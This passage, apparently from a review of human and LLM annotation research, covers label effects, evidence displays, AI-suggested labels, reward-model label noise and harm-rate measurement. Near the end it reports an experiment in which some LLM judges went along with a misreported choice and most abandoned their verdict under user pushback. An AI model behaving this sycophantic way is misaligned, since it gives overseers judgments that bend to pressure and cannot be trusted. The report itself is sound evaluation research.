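*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) found a smaller effect in a literary experiment. It used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 styles, and paired 30 of these versions, in English translation, with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. Each of 556 people saw five pairs and chose the text that better matched the style. They chose GPT-4's text 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels, a difference of 13.7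 points between the two labeled groups. The human label named Queneau, so part of the effect may have come from his prestige. The original labels also shifted language models' choices, by 34.3 points, but Haverals and Martin tested neutral labels only on the models.

In one pair from that study, the text was supposed to avoid the letter "e", a rule readers could check, and GPT-4 had used it nine times. People chose GPT-4's text less often when it carried the human label (6 of 33) than the AI label (12 of 31). The numbers are too small to show a real reversal, but there is no sign that the human label helped the text that broke the rule.

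Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found that author labels had no reliable effect on ratings of short fiction. Each participant read one story of about 200 words and rated it from 1 to 7 for creativity, enjoyment, originality and whether they would recommend it. Claude had written both stories, but the page credited them to "J. Taylor", to Claude or to nobody. The average rating was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with none. Participants still took the label into account when estimating how long the story had taken to write, giving about 148 minutes with the human label and 6 minutes with the AI label.

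### Why the label studies differ

| Study | Judgments | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 16,200 | Chose between a human text and an AI text | Swapping labels moved choices by 32 to 37 points |
| Haverals and Martin | 2,780 | Chose between a human text and an AI text | Swapping labels moved choices by 13.7 points |
| Todasco and Cesare | 254 | Rated one AI-written story | Difference of 0.2 on a seven-point scale, not significant |

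Part of the difference arises because the label's effect is counted twice when researchers swap the labels on a pair of texts, since one text loses the human label and the other gains it, but only once when they change the label on a single story. In the literary study, each set of labels moved choices by only about 7 points compared with the unlabeled group.

The fiction study was also much smaller. Its ratings varied enough that the true gap between the human and AI labels could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.2 to +0.6 points. The effect in the literary study converts roughly to a fifth of a standard deviation, or about 0.3 points on this scale. Todasco and Cesare could easily have missed an effect of that size, and they say their study could detect medium effects but not small ones. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the literary study.

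The labels in the fiction study may also have been easier to overlook. Of its 300 participants, 43 could not correctly recall the stated author, and the researchers excluded them. Zhu and colleagues' workers could see both labels as they chose, and some may have used them to avoid reading two texts.

Large effects can also occur without pairwise comparison. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people each rate the logic of 32 news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. People had written all the comments with some help from AI, so they were not ordinary model outputs. Each participant saw either the same author label on every comment or no label at all.

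The label hardly affected ratings of the sound comments, but comments with fallacies averaged 3.35 when labeled as human-written, 2.53 when labeled as AI-written, and 2.40 without a label. The human label seems to have made people less critical, since the AI label produced about the same ratings as no label. Participants who saw a human label, with or without AI assistance, also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less carefully.

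The size of a label's effect probably also depends on the question. An author's identity has no bearing on whether an argument is valid, so Nahar and colleagues found a clear error in judgment. But someone might reasonably value a letter about a dead dog more if a friend wrote it than if a chatbot did. A developer who wants to compare only the words should still hide the author, as Arena does with model names. None of these studies tested whether people treat one AI company's name differently from another's.

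### Reading an answer or hearing it

Annotators usually read a chatbot's answers, but many people now hear them from voice assistants. In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) had people read or listen to GPT-4's answers to 80 prompts and rate them on scales from 0 to 2. Scores for helpfulness, relevance and accuracy were nearly the same in both formats. The score for suitable length fell from 1.70 in writing to 1.44 in speech, mostly because listeners found the answers too long. Scores for amount of information and ease of understanding also fell.

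These were ratings of single answers, and every answer could have lost points without changing which of two scored higher. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) tested pairs of answers to 100 prompts from PRISM. They randomly assigned 94 people to read the answers or hear them in a computer voice. Each answer received ratings from about nine people in each group.

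Readers and listeners gave the higher average rating to the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Some disagreement was likely anyway, because nine people's ratings still contain noise. If the medium made no difference and the gap between two answers' ratings were as reliable as the average ratings, the groups would have agreed on about 78 prompts. Many pairs were close, so the gaps were probably less reliable and the expected agreement lower. Agreement rose when the researchers counted only pairs with a clear winner.

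A second analysis gives better evidence that the medium mattered. The effect of listening varied from prompt to prompt by more than chance would explain, although the analysis found no general shift towards one kind of answer. The groups chose different winners for 68% of the prompts that needed the earlier conversation to make sense, and for 35% of those that stood alone.

Both readers and listeners favored long answers, but the advantage was about 40% larger among readers. Listeners can't skim an answer or see at a glance how long it is. In their written reasons, readers mentioned detail more often, while listeners more often used words such as "help" and "user". Listeners also chose a winner based on smaller differences in their ratings than readers did. A more expressive voice removed much of that difference, so the voice itself may also have affected their judgments.

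Readers and listeners can prefer different answers without either group being wrong, since an answer that reads well can be tedious to hear. Developers of voice assistants should therefore have annotators listen to the answers. Broukhim and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of converting written answers to speech and assuming that readers' preferences still apply.

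## Do evidence displays and AI suggestions make annotators more accurate?

Readers and listeners can prefer different answers without either group being wrong, so comparing their choices can't show who judged better. Most preference studies can measure only whether a change to the interface shifted people's choices, but studies with gold labels can also measure whether it made annotators more accurate.

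Gold labels matter even more when annotators see an AI's suggestion, because they let researchers separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. Annotators who copy a good AI will become more accurate on average, but they will also copy its mistakes. Over-reliance means following a wrong AI suggestion when one's own judgment would have been right.

### Splitting answers into claims

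Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, tried to help annotators compare long answers without telling them which is better. Annotators who click a "decompose" button see each answer as a list of short claims, with the original text still on the screen. The software prepares the lists in three steps:

1. GPT-4 splits each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information, keeping the original wording where it can. A sentence about someone who wrote and directed two short films becomes one claim about writing them and another about directing them.
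2. Another model scores how relevant each claim is to the conversation, from 0 to 1. The page prints less relevant claims in a lighter gray.
3. The software finds claims in the two answers that mean nearly the same thing, draws a line between them and labels the line with a keyword. Pointing at a claim highlights the claims linked to it.

For the planet question, the page might link the statements in each answer that Venus comes closest to Earth. The annotator could then see that the answers agree on this and that only answer B mentions the average distance.

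In the main experiment, 160 people each compared five pairs of answers on an ordinary page and five with DxHF, choosing the more helpful answer in each pair. They chose the correct answer 61.6% of the time on the ordinary page and 66.3% with DxHF (p = 0.029), but took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF. The gain rose to 6.4 points when Shi and colleagues excluded people who said they were completely certain.

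"Correct" here means that annotators chose the same answer as the existing label in Bai and colleagues' dataset. That label records one earlier crowd worker's preference, so it is not a gold label in the usual sense. Random errors in the labels would hide part of any real improvement. If the labels were right 80% of the time and their errors were unrelated to the new annotators' errors, true accuracy would be about 69% on the ordinary page and 77% with DxHF, a gain of almost 8 points. But if DxHF helped people notice a false claim that the earlier worker had missed, the study would count their better judgment as a mistake.

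The study also used only ten pairs of answers, so a 47-point improvement on one pair, with no change on the other nine, would produce the whole 4.7-point difference. The statistical test compared people, so it suggests that other people would also do better with DxHF on these ten pairs, but it doesn't show whether DxHF would help with other answers.

In a smaller test with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and about 63% without the gray shading. Each version received only 108 judgments, too few to tell which feature helped.

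Shi and colleagues say that DxHF is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence, because those depend on the whole text. So it would be of little use for the replies about the dead dog. They also acknowledge that the language model behind the display could introduce its own bias, for instance by fading a claim that matters.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict became the gold label.

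The team also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations as evidence, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

Over the whole set, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual annotators working alone 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was 60.5%, while a majority vote of annotators reached 71.3%. The researchers therefore let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and gave the rest to people, which raised accuracy over the whole set to 89.3%.

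They then tested whether the AI could help people with those 280 sentences, even though it was worse at judging them. They assigned a separate group, averaging 72 people, to each of ten conditions. One group worked without help. The others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, such as search results alone, search results with the selected evidence, or combinations that included its reasoning, verdict and confidence. One group saw a "debate" made up of two AI-written arguments, one for the sentence being accurate and one for it being inaccurate.

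Search results with evidence raised individual accuracy from 67.3% unaided to 73.3%. None of the other eight displays produced a significant improvement. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the debate. One figure caption in the paper lists unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the detailed results.

The table shows why the verdict did not help more. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

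| Help on the screen | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Annotators who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were the most accurate when the AI was right, but much less accurate than people with no help when it was wrong. They over-relied on the AI even though the page displayed warnings in several places that it could be misleading. Showing only the quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may still have been useful when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

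The better display depends on how often the AI is right. If annotators reacted to other sentences as they did to these, showing the verdict would make them more accurate than showing only evidence whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Some other displays outperformed evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident, but on those sentences the AI alone was more accurate than the annotators who used it. A developer who cared only about accuracy could therefore use the AI without annotators for those sentences.

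The harm from verdicts with reasoning is well established (p < 0.001), but the benefit of evidence is less certain (p = 0.023). The researchers compared each of nine displays against a condition with no help. If none of the displays worked, there would still be a roughly 19% chance of at least one result this strong. Overall accuracy was also 3.5 points higher with evidence than with reasoning and a verdict, but this difference was not statistically significant.

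The team repeated three of the conditions with a bonus that doubled the hourly pay of annotators who got at least 80% right. The bonus did not eliminate over-reliance. Evidence no longer made a significant difference to accuracy, which was 72.4% with evidence and 68.9% for unaided annotators.

### What changed with practice

In a later wave, Jain and colleagues drew on the same pool of annotators, who by then had more practice at checking facts. Unaided accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences had risen to 74.1%. Showing evidence no longer significantly improved accuracy, and the full display, with verdicts and confidence scores, lowered it to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

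Skilled annotators may gain little from quotations they could have found themselves, and they have more accuracy to lose by deferring to an AI that is right 60.5% of the time. Practice may not fully explain their higher accuracy, since less accurate people may have left the pool. In either case, a developer who had tested the displays only on newcomers would have kept paying for them after they stopped helping.

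This also complicates the paper's best result. Between the two waves, the researchers collected more judgments from 264 people who saw search results and evidence. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences. Using those votes for the difficult sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy over the whole set, two percentage points more than with the original unaided annotators. But people who had taken part before could join this round, so some of the gain may have come from experience. In the later wave, the same method was 90.3% accurate with unaided annotators and 90.5% accurate with annotators who saw evidence. Sending the difficult sentences to people was always more accurate than using the AI alone, whether or not those people saw evidence.

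### Passages, explanations and citations

Two studies from 2026 also compared source material with AI explanations. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check answers that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The questions included where a study took place and what it found. The researchers deliberately made about 30% of the answers false. One group could open the whole article, a second saw the three passages that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

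| What people could see | Time per correct judgment | Accuracy | Answers accepted as true | False answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were false.

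The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy and were about equally confident. But people who saw explanations missed more than half of the false answers. This hardly affected their overall accuracy because 70% of the answers were true. If half of the answers had been false and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 82% with the article or the passages and 69% with the explanations.

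The effect on a measured error rate would be even larger. A developer who relied on the group with explanations would conclude that 13.5% of the answers were false, less than half the true figure. Relying on the group with passages would give an estimate of 35.3%, which is somewhat too high because that group also rejected some true answers.

However, the explanations were unusually misleading. Irons and colleagues prompted the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, although it sometimes objected. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so participants usually read a defense of the answer believing it was a check. A model that looked for errors might have caused less over-reliance.

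Three short passages may not contain everything needed to check a summary. When answers were lists or summaries, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They also scored higher than people with passages, but that difference could be chance.

The other study found no such harm from explanations. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people considered eight claims from fact-checking websites, each shown with an AI's verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and another saw no explanation. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same page. They then chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

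People used correct verdicts 73.4% of the time and incorrect ones 35.7% of the time, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. They used incorrect verdicts 39.5% of the time when given an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% when given an explanation of the uncertainty and 35.5% when given neither.

Easy access to the evidence is one likely reason. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies cited by Warren and colleagues, only 10 to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people who saw the AI's explanation could not open the article at all. Even with easy access, explanations reduced reading somewhat. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57% of those who had one.

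These results don't necessarily conflict with the DeepMind experiments, where annotators over-relied on verdicts even with the evidence in front of them. Everyone in the study by Warren and colleagues saw a verdict, so it can't show how people would have done without one. It suggests only that adding an explanation to a verdict does little further harm when people can easily read the evidence. Warren and colleagues also let people choose "do more research", which may mean that they had spotted the AI's mistake or were simply unsure, whereas the DeepMind team asked its annotators to avoid skipping sentences or answering that they couldn't judge them.

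Evidence can also mislead people when it accompanies an answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that 46 physicians' accuracy on medical questions rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When the physicians were initially wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When they were initially right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a citation and only 35% of the time with one.

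The physicians judged whether each citation supported the answer, and some may have rated a citation as supportive because the answer had already convinced them. The study therefore can't show how much of the shift the citations caused. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that evidence can be shown in any form without misleading annotators. The physicians saw sources cited in support of a conclusion, while the DeepMind annotators who did well saw quotations without a conclusion.

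### Suggested labels without an answer key

Many annotation projects fill in a suggested label, which the annotator can accept or change. The best-known experiments on this method used transcripts of people talking, not model outputs, and had no gold labels.

In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts tagged paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India with any of 20 topics. Each expert tagged one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's tags already in place. On a scale where 0% is chance agreement and 100% is perfect, the experts' agreement with GPT-4 averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its tags. Agreement was higher with the tags for all four transcripts. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with the tags, at 225 words a minute instead of 96, excluding one expert whose work was interrupted.

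An earlier stage of the study gives some reason to doubt that the experts accepted the tags because they were good. Two experts drew up a list of topics after seeing GPT-4's list, and two did so without it. The pair who saw the list mostly merged or deleted GPT-4's topics instead of adding new ones. The final list, which all four experts agreed on, included five topics that GPT-4 had missed, such as policing and surveillance. If all four had started from GPT-4's list, they might have left these out.

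In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) report a much larger experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, workers labeled 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, with five people judging each excerpt. Some worked without suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels as a list of suggested tags, as a list described as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted on the form.

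| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that a majority also chose | 40% | 81 to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28 to 38% |
| Seconds per excerpt | 54 | 66 to 79 |

Unlike the experts, these workers did not get faster, partly because those with suggestions had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They did feel more confident. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as people who worked alone, so they had not stopped reading altogether.

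The suggestions also changed what a researcher could conclude about the speakers. A majority of annotators tagged "Basing decisions on data" as a motive in 4 of the 200 excerpts when they worked without suggestions, and in 19 when they had the list. A researcher could conclude from the first figure that data hardly mattered to people's decisions about vaccination, and from the second that it was one of their main motives.

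Suggestions can also make a model look better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the majority labels using F1, which falls when a model adds labels people didn't choose or misses ones they did, and reaches 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 went from 0.44 to 0.79 when people saw its own suggestions. Both scores rose even though neither model had improved. A developer who tests an LLM judge against people who have seen its verdicts will get a similarly inflated score.

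### Why agreement can rise while accuracy falls

An annotator may accept an AI suggestion because it corrected a mistake or because accepting it took less effort. In both cases, annotators agree more with the AI. They also agree more with each other because they all see the same suggestion, much as a shared reference score can pull people's ratings together.

Suppose annotators answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 70% of the time when working alone. They then see suggestions from an AI that is right 60% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs. They copy the AI's suggestion half the time and judge for themselves otherwise.

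| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between an annotator and the AI | 54% | 77% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy of one annotator | 70% | 65% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 84% | 68% |

A developer without gold labels would see only the first two rows and might think the suggestions had worked. But agreement between annotators can rise whether their judgments get better or worse. If the AI were right 90% of the time instead, agreement would also rise, to about 73%, but each annotator's accuracy would rise to 80%.

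A majority vote loses far more accuracy than individual annotators do, because copying the same suggestion gives annotators the same errors. The DeepMind data fit this pattern. The combined accuracy figures from the later wave imply that a majority of unaided annotators was right on about 78% of the difficult sentences, compared with 74% for individuals. When the screen showed verdicts and confidence scores, the majority was right on about 69% and individuals on 70%.

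On subjective tasks there may be no correct label to lose, and a developer who deliberately steers annotators might even welcome the higher agreement.

A better page layout can also raise agreement without necessarily making ratings more accurate. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues redesigned a page for rating chatbot answers to keep the text visible during scrolling and make definitions easier to find. The consistency of the ratings rose from 0.965 to 0.975, where 1 is perfect, and people chose the middle rating 33 times instead of 59. They also took 16 minutes longer on average, mostly because they wrote more about their reasons. Only five people used each version, and the redesign also changed the labels on the rating scale, which could explain the drop in middle ratings. The study had no gold labels, so it's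 unclear whether the new ratings were more accurate.

Annotators can use an AI's suggestions and still make independent judgments if they see the suggestions only after committing to an answer. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what sentences reveal about the speaker, uses this order because of the experiments by Choi and colleagues and Schroeder and colleagues. *PrivacyAlign* also used it, and Jain and colleagues cite research in which making people decide first reduced over-reliance.

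The AI can still catch mistakes this way. In *WhoSaidIt*, an expert reviewed sentences where the model and the annotators disagreed. The expert judged that the annotators had rarely applied a label wrongly but had often missed about half of the cases where it belonged. The model had caught some of the missed cases, such as an Italian sentence complaining that something didn't look vegetarian. The annotators probably missed a smaller share of labels overall, since the expert looked only at disputed sentences. A developer who lets annotators revise their answers can keep both versions, have experts check a sample of the changes and count how many were improvements.

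## Do these effects change model rankings, trained models and safety figures?

Developers usually combine thousands of human judgments to rank models, train a reward model or estimate how often a chatbot's answers are harmful. Some of the shifts caused by wording and layout cancel out in the combined result, and others change it.

### Close rankings and wide gaps

If a new rating page makes annotators take half a point off answers that sound unsure, cautious models may fall in the ranking. A shift in ratings can reorder two models only if it changes one model's score more than the other's and that difference is larger than the original gap between them.

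A small difference in formatting could change the order of closely ranked models. On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, or 2.30 in log-odds. On Compar:IA, one standard deviation of extra bold text was associated with a gain of 0.104 in log-odds, which is worth 0.104 × 400/2.30 = 18 Arena points. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points. If Arena's visitors like bold text as much as Compar:IA's French voters did, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in bold text could create that lead or hide a real one. Overturning a 100-point lead would take more than five standard deviations.

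This helps explain how style control could move some models on Compar:IA by more than 40 places while leaving the overall order much the same. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the reward models whose order depended on the format were also close, never more than six percentage points apart.

### Swapped labels and reward models

Developers train reward models on choices between two answers, so a shift that affects both answers equally does not affect training. Random errors do affect it. Wu measured this effect by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some of the 160,800 training pairs in Bai and colleagues' dataset, training reward models on the altered labels, and testing them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

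One main measure was pairwise accuracy, which is how often the reward model gives the chosen answer the higher score. The other was the reward margin, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, averaged over the test pairs. Wu swapped 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels at random and fitted a curve to the margins. By this estimate, the margin halves when 16.3% of labels are wrong for a small network with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% are wrong for one with 2 billion. Pairwise accuracy changed little in comparison, and for the small network it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped.

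The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this. If annotators would choose answer A with probability p, and a share s of the labels is then swapped at random, the labels favor A with probability

(1 - s)p + s(1 - p)

If the score gap is 1, p is 0.73. Swapping 16% of the labels lowers the probability to 0.66 and the gap to about 0.65, and swapping 30% lowers them to 0.59 and 0.37. But the gap stays above zero until half the labels are wrong, so a reward model with enough data would still rank A first.

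A reward model with smaller margins is therefore not necessarily worse. If every score were halved, the same answers would still score highest. Smaller margins can still affect RLHF, because developers usually balance the reward against a penalty for straying too far from the original model, and smaller differences in reward carry less weight against that penalty.

The individual test pairs give better evidence of damage. With 10% of the labels swapped, the small network's preferred answer differed from the uncorrupted network's on 11.3% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Retraining on the original labels with a different random starting point would probably have changed some of these preferences too.

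Wu also tested whether the corrupted reward models would pick worse answers in best-of-n selection, where the developer generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had a reward model trained on the original labels score the selected answers. Selection raised this score by 0.335 when no labels were swapped and by almost nothing when half were, as expected, since labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. The results at lower rates are more informative, because the gain shrank progressively as more labels were swapped. No person judged the selected answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether users would have noticed the difference.

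A developer watching only the corrupted reward model would have seen its scores rise as n grew, even with half the labels swapped. The rise was inevitable, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32.

### Errors on close calls

Which labels are wrong may matter more than how many are wrong. Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest margins or the 30% with the smallest. Swapping the large-margin pairs left the reward signal largely intact, but swapping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed it. In the second case, the small network's preferences changed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 44% when Wu swapped half of all labels at random.

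Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns, which is true when the pairs are correctly labeled. If the network already gives the chosen answer a 95% chance of winning, training on that pair changes the network little. But if the label on such a pair is swapped, the error is large and should pull the network strongly in the wrong direction. One might therefore have expected swapped labels to do more damage on clear pairs than on close ones, and the result needs repeating before developers rely on it.

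Wu also swapped every label in the targeted group. Annotators who guess on close calls would get only about half of them wrong. They would get nearly all of them wrong only if something systematically biased their choices, such as a question that leads people to choose the blander of two similar answers.

Wu imposed the errors, so the experiment doesn't measure how many labels are wrong in practice. Wu infers that the dataset already contained 10 to 15% noise, because Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators only 63% of the time. But if both groups made independent errors at the same rate, the noise would be about 25% (0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63). Wu's swaps added to these existing errors. Wu suggests that larger reward models may tolerate more errors, and developers' models typically have at least 7 billion parameters.

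Systematic errors are harder to detect than random ones. If a question leads annotators to favor longer answers, a reward model that learns this preference will score higher on test pairs that annotators judged under the same question. Random errors can also make reward correlate more strongly with answer length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped.

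The closest evidence from real changes in layout comes from Kern and colleagues, who studied labels for tweets. They found only small accuracy differences between classifiers trained on labels from five layouts, but the layouts affected how much data the classifiers needed. When people had judged all the tweets for offensive language before starting on hate speech, the hate speech classifier needed more examples to perform acceptably. The researchers trained only one classifier at each dataset size, so chance may explain some of this.

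### Two harm rates for the same answers

A shift in annotators' judgments can cancel out when they compare two answers, but it directly changes a harm rate because each answer is judged on its own. Suppose two developers have annotators judge the same 1,000 chatbot answers. One asks whether each answer is offensive and then whether it is harmful, and the other asks about harm first. The first reports that 39% of the answers are harmful, and the second reports 47%. These are close to the percentages Beck and colleagues found for hate speech in tweets when they changed the order of two similar questions.

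The developers also publish 95% intervals, which cover the chance variation in which answers they happened to test:

| Answers tested | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 to 49% | 37 to 57% |
| 1,000 | 36 to 42% | 44 to 50% |
| 10,000 | 38 to 40% | 46 to 48% |

With 100 answers, the intervals overlap and a reader might attribute the difference to chance. A larger sample makes each figure more precise but doesn't bring the two closer together, so with 10,000 answers the reader would confidently conclude that the second developer's chatbot is more harmful, even though both developers tested the same answers.

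Most published harm rates are far below 39%. No experiment has shown that the gap shrinks in proportion at lower rates, but if it did, the developers might report 3.9% and 4.7%. With 1,000 answers, each figure would have a margin of error of more than one percentage point, so the difference could not be distinguished from chance. Detecting it would take about 10,000 answers.

A developer that compares two of its own chatbots using the same questions is on safer ground, because both rates will usually shift in the same direction. But the shifts may differ in size if one chatbot produces more borderline answers. Suppose again that annotators flag 60% of borderline answers when asked about prohibited features and 40% when asked whether the answer breaks a rule. Two chatbots each give 1,000 answers:

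| | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful answers | 10 | 24 |
| Borderline answers | 40 | 10 |
| Harm rate, asked about features | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Harm rate, asked about the rule | 2.6% | 2.8% |

Which chatbot looks safer depends on the question asked. If the developer had set a limit of 3%, the question would also determine whether chatbot X could be released.

Repeated judgments probably also vary most in borderline cases. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommendation systems in which people changed middling ratings more often than extreme ones when asked again. The choice of annotators can also change the verdict in such cases. Ghafouri and colleagues reported that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm.

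### Adding the design to the margin of error

A margin of error could include the choice of questionnaire as well as the choice of answers. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, calculated such a margin for language models used as annotators. Seven models labeled the same 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues had given to people. The researchers kept the definitions of offensive language and hate speech the same, but varied whether they asked about the two together (in either order) or separately, whether the model saw one tweet or six, and whether it also had to give its confidence. They ran each of the 12 resulting designs three times with every model.

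The table shows the margin of error on the percentage of tweets labeled offensive or hateful as the researchers added one source of variation after another.

| Sources of variation included | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Which tweets were sampled | ±1.5 points | ±1.7 points |
| Repeated runs | ±1.6 | ±1.8 |
| Task design | ±11.1 | ±11.4 |
| Choice of model | ±12.8 | ±17.7 |

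Reiter and colleagues use the term "instrument uncertainty" for the uncertainty that comes from the task design and the model. Their design effect, the variance from all sources divided by the variance from sampling alone, was 76.7 for offensive language and 110.6 for hate speech. At 76.7, a percentage estimated from 3,000 tweets is only as precise as one estimated from 39 tweets would be if sampling were the only source of error.

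For people, the design effects were between 13 and 15, based on the five layouts that Kern and colleagues tested. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for language models, which also include the choice among seven models. A fairer comparison uses only the variation between designs and leaves out designs that asked for confidence, because no human layout did. On this basis, the standard deviation of the percentage was 4.6 points for language models and 3.3 for people on offensive language, and 5.1 for models and 2.7 for people on hate speech. The designs given to people and models still weren't identical.

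The effect of layout on human labels is still large enough to matter. Across the five layouts, people labeled about 56% of the tweets as offensive, with a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points from sampling alone. Treating the layouts as a random sample of those a researcher might reasonably choose raises the margin to about 6.7 points. Using 30,000 tweets instead of 3,000 would reduce it only to about 6.5.

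These numbers come from tweets and two categories that people often disagree about. A question with a clear answer, such as which planet is nearest, might produce a much smaller design effect. Reiter and colleagues also kept the wording constant, so their margins exclude the effect of wording, which is one of the main differences between real questionnaires.

### Replacing people with language models

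LLM judges don't tire and can repeat an evaluation cheaply, but their consistency can be misleading. When Reiter and colleagues gave a model the same design again, it produced nearly the same labels, with agreement of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement fell to 0.76 when the design changed, and to 0.54 between the models and the majority of human annotators. The share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0%, depending on the model and design.

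The language models' labels for individual tweets agreed across designs slightly more than people's majority labels did across layouts. Agreement between the majority labels ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Different people judged the tweets in each layout, so much of their disagreement may have been ordinary variation that cancels out over 3,000 tweets. The language models' labels changed less often, but the changes went more consistently in one direction, so the total moved further.

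Testing a questionnaire on people doesn't show how it will affect a language model. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by about 6 points but raised the share that language models called offensive by about 3. Confidence scores don't solve the problem, because asking for them raised the share labeled offensive by 2.3 points, and models reported less confidence in the same tweets when they appeared in groups of six.

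Wu also tested whether language models acting as judges would correct a user who misreported their choice. Each of fifteen models chose between two answers and gave its reasons. Wu then thanked it for choosing the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six went along with it in 4 to 33% of cases. When the models had given no reasons with their first choice, four of them accepted the mistake significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate, for example, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

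Open disagreement had a much stronger effect. In another condition, Wu correctly named the model's choice but said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median model switched 91.4% of the time. Most LLM judges give one verdict without being challenged, so this matters mainly for systems where a person or another model can dispute the verdict. The fifteen models were also much less capable than those available in late 2026. Still, the experiment gives no reason to assume that replacing people with models makes judgments independent of the procedure.

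### What developers and researchers report

Readers need to know what a questionnaire asked to estimate how much it might have shifted a figure. Recent safety documents handle this differently. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* states that the safety results it lists come from automated evaluations, not from human evaluation or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). It reports them as changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro, not as harm rates.

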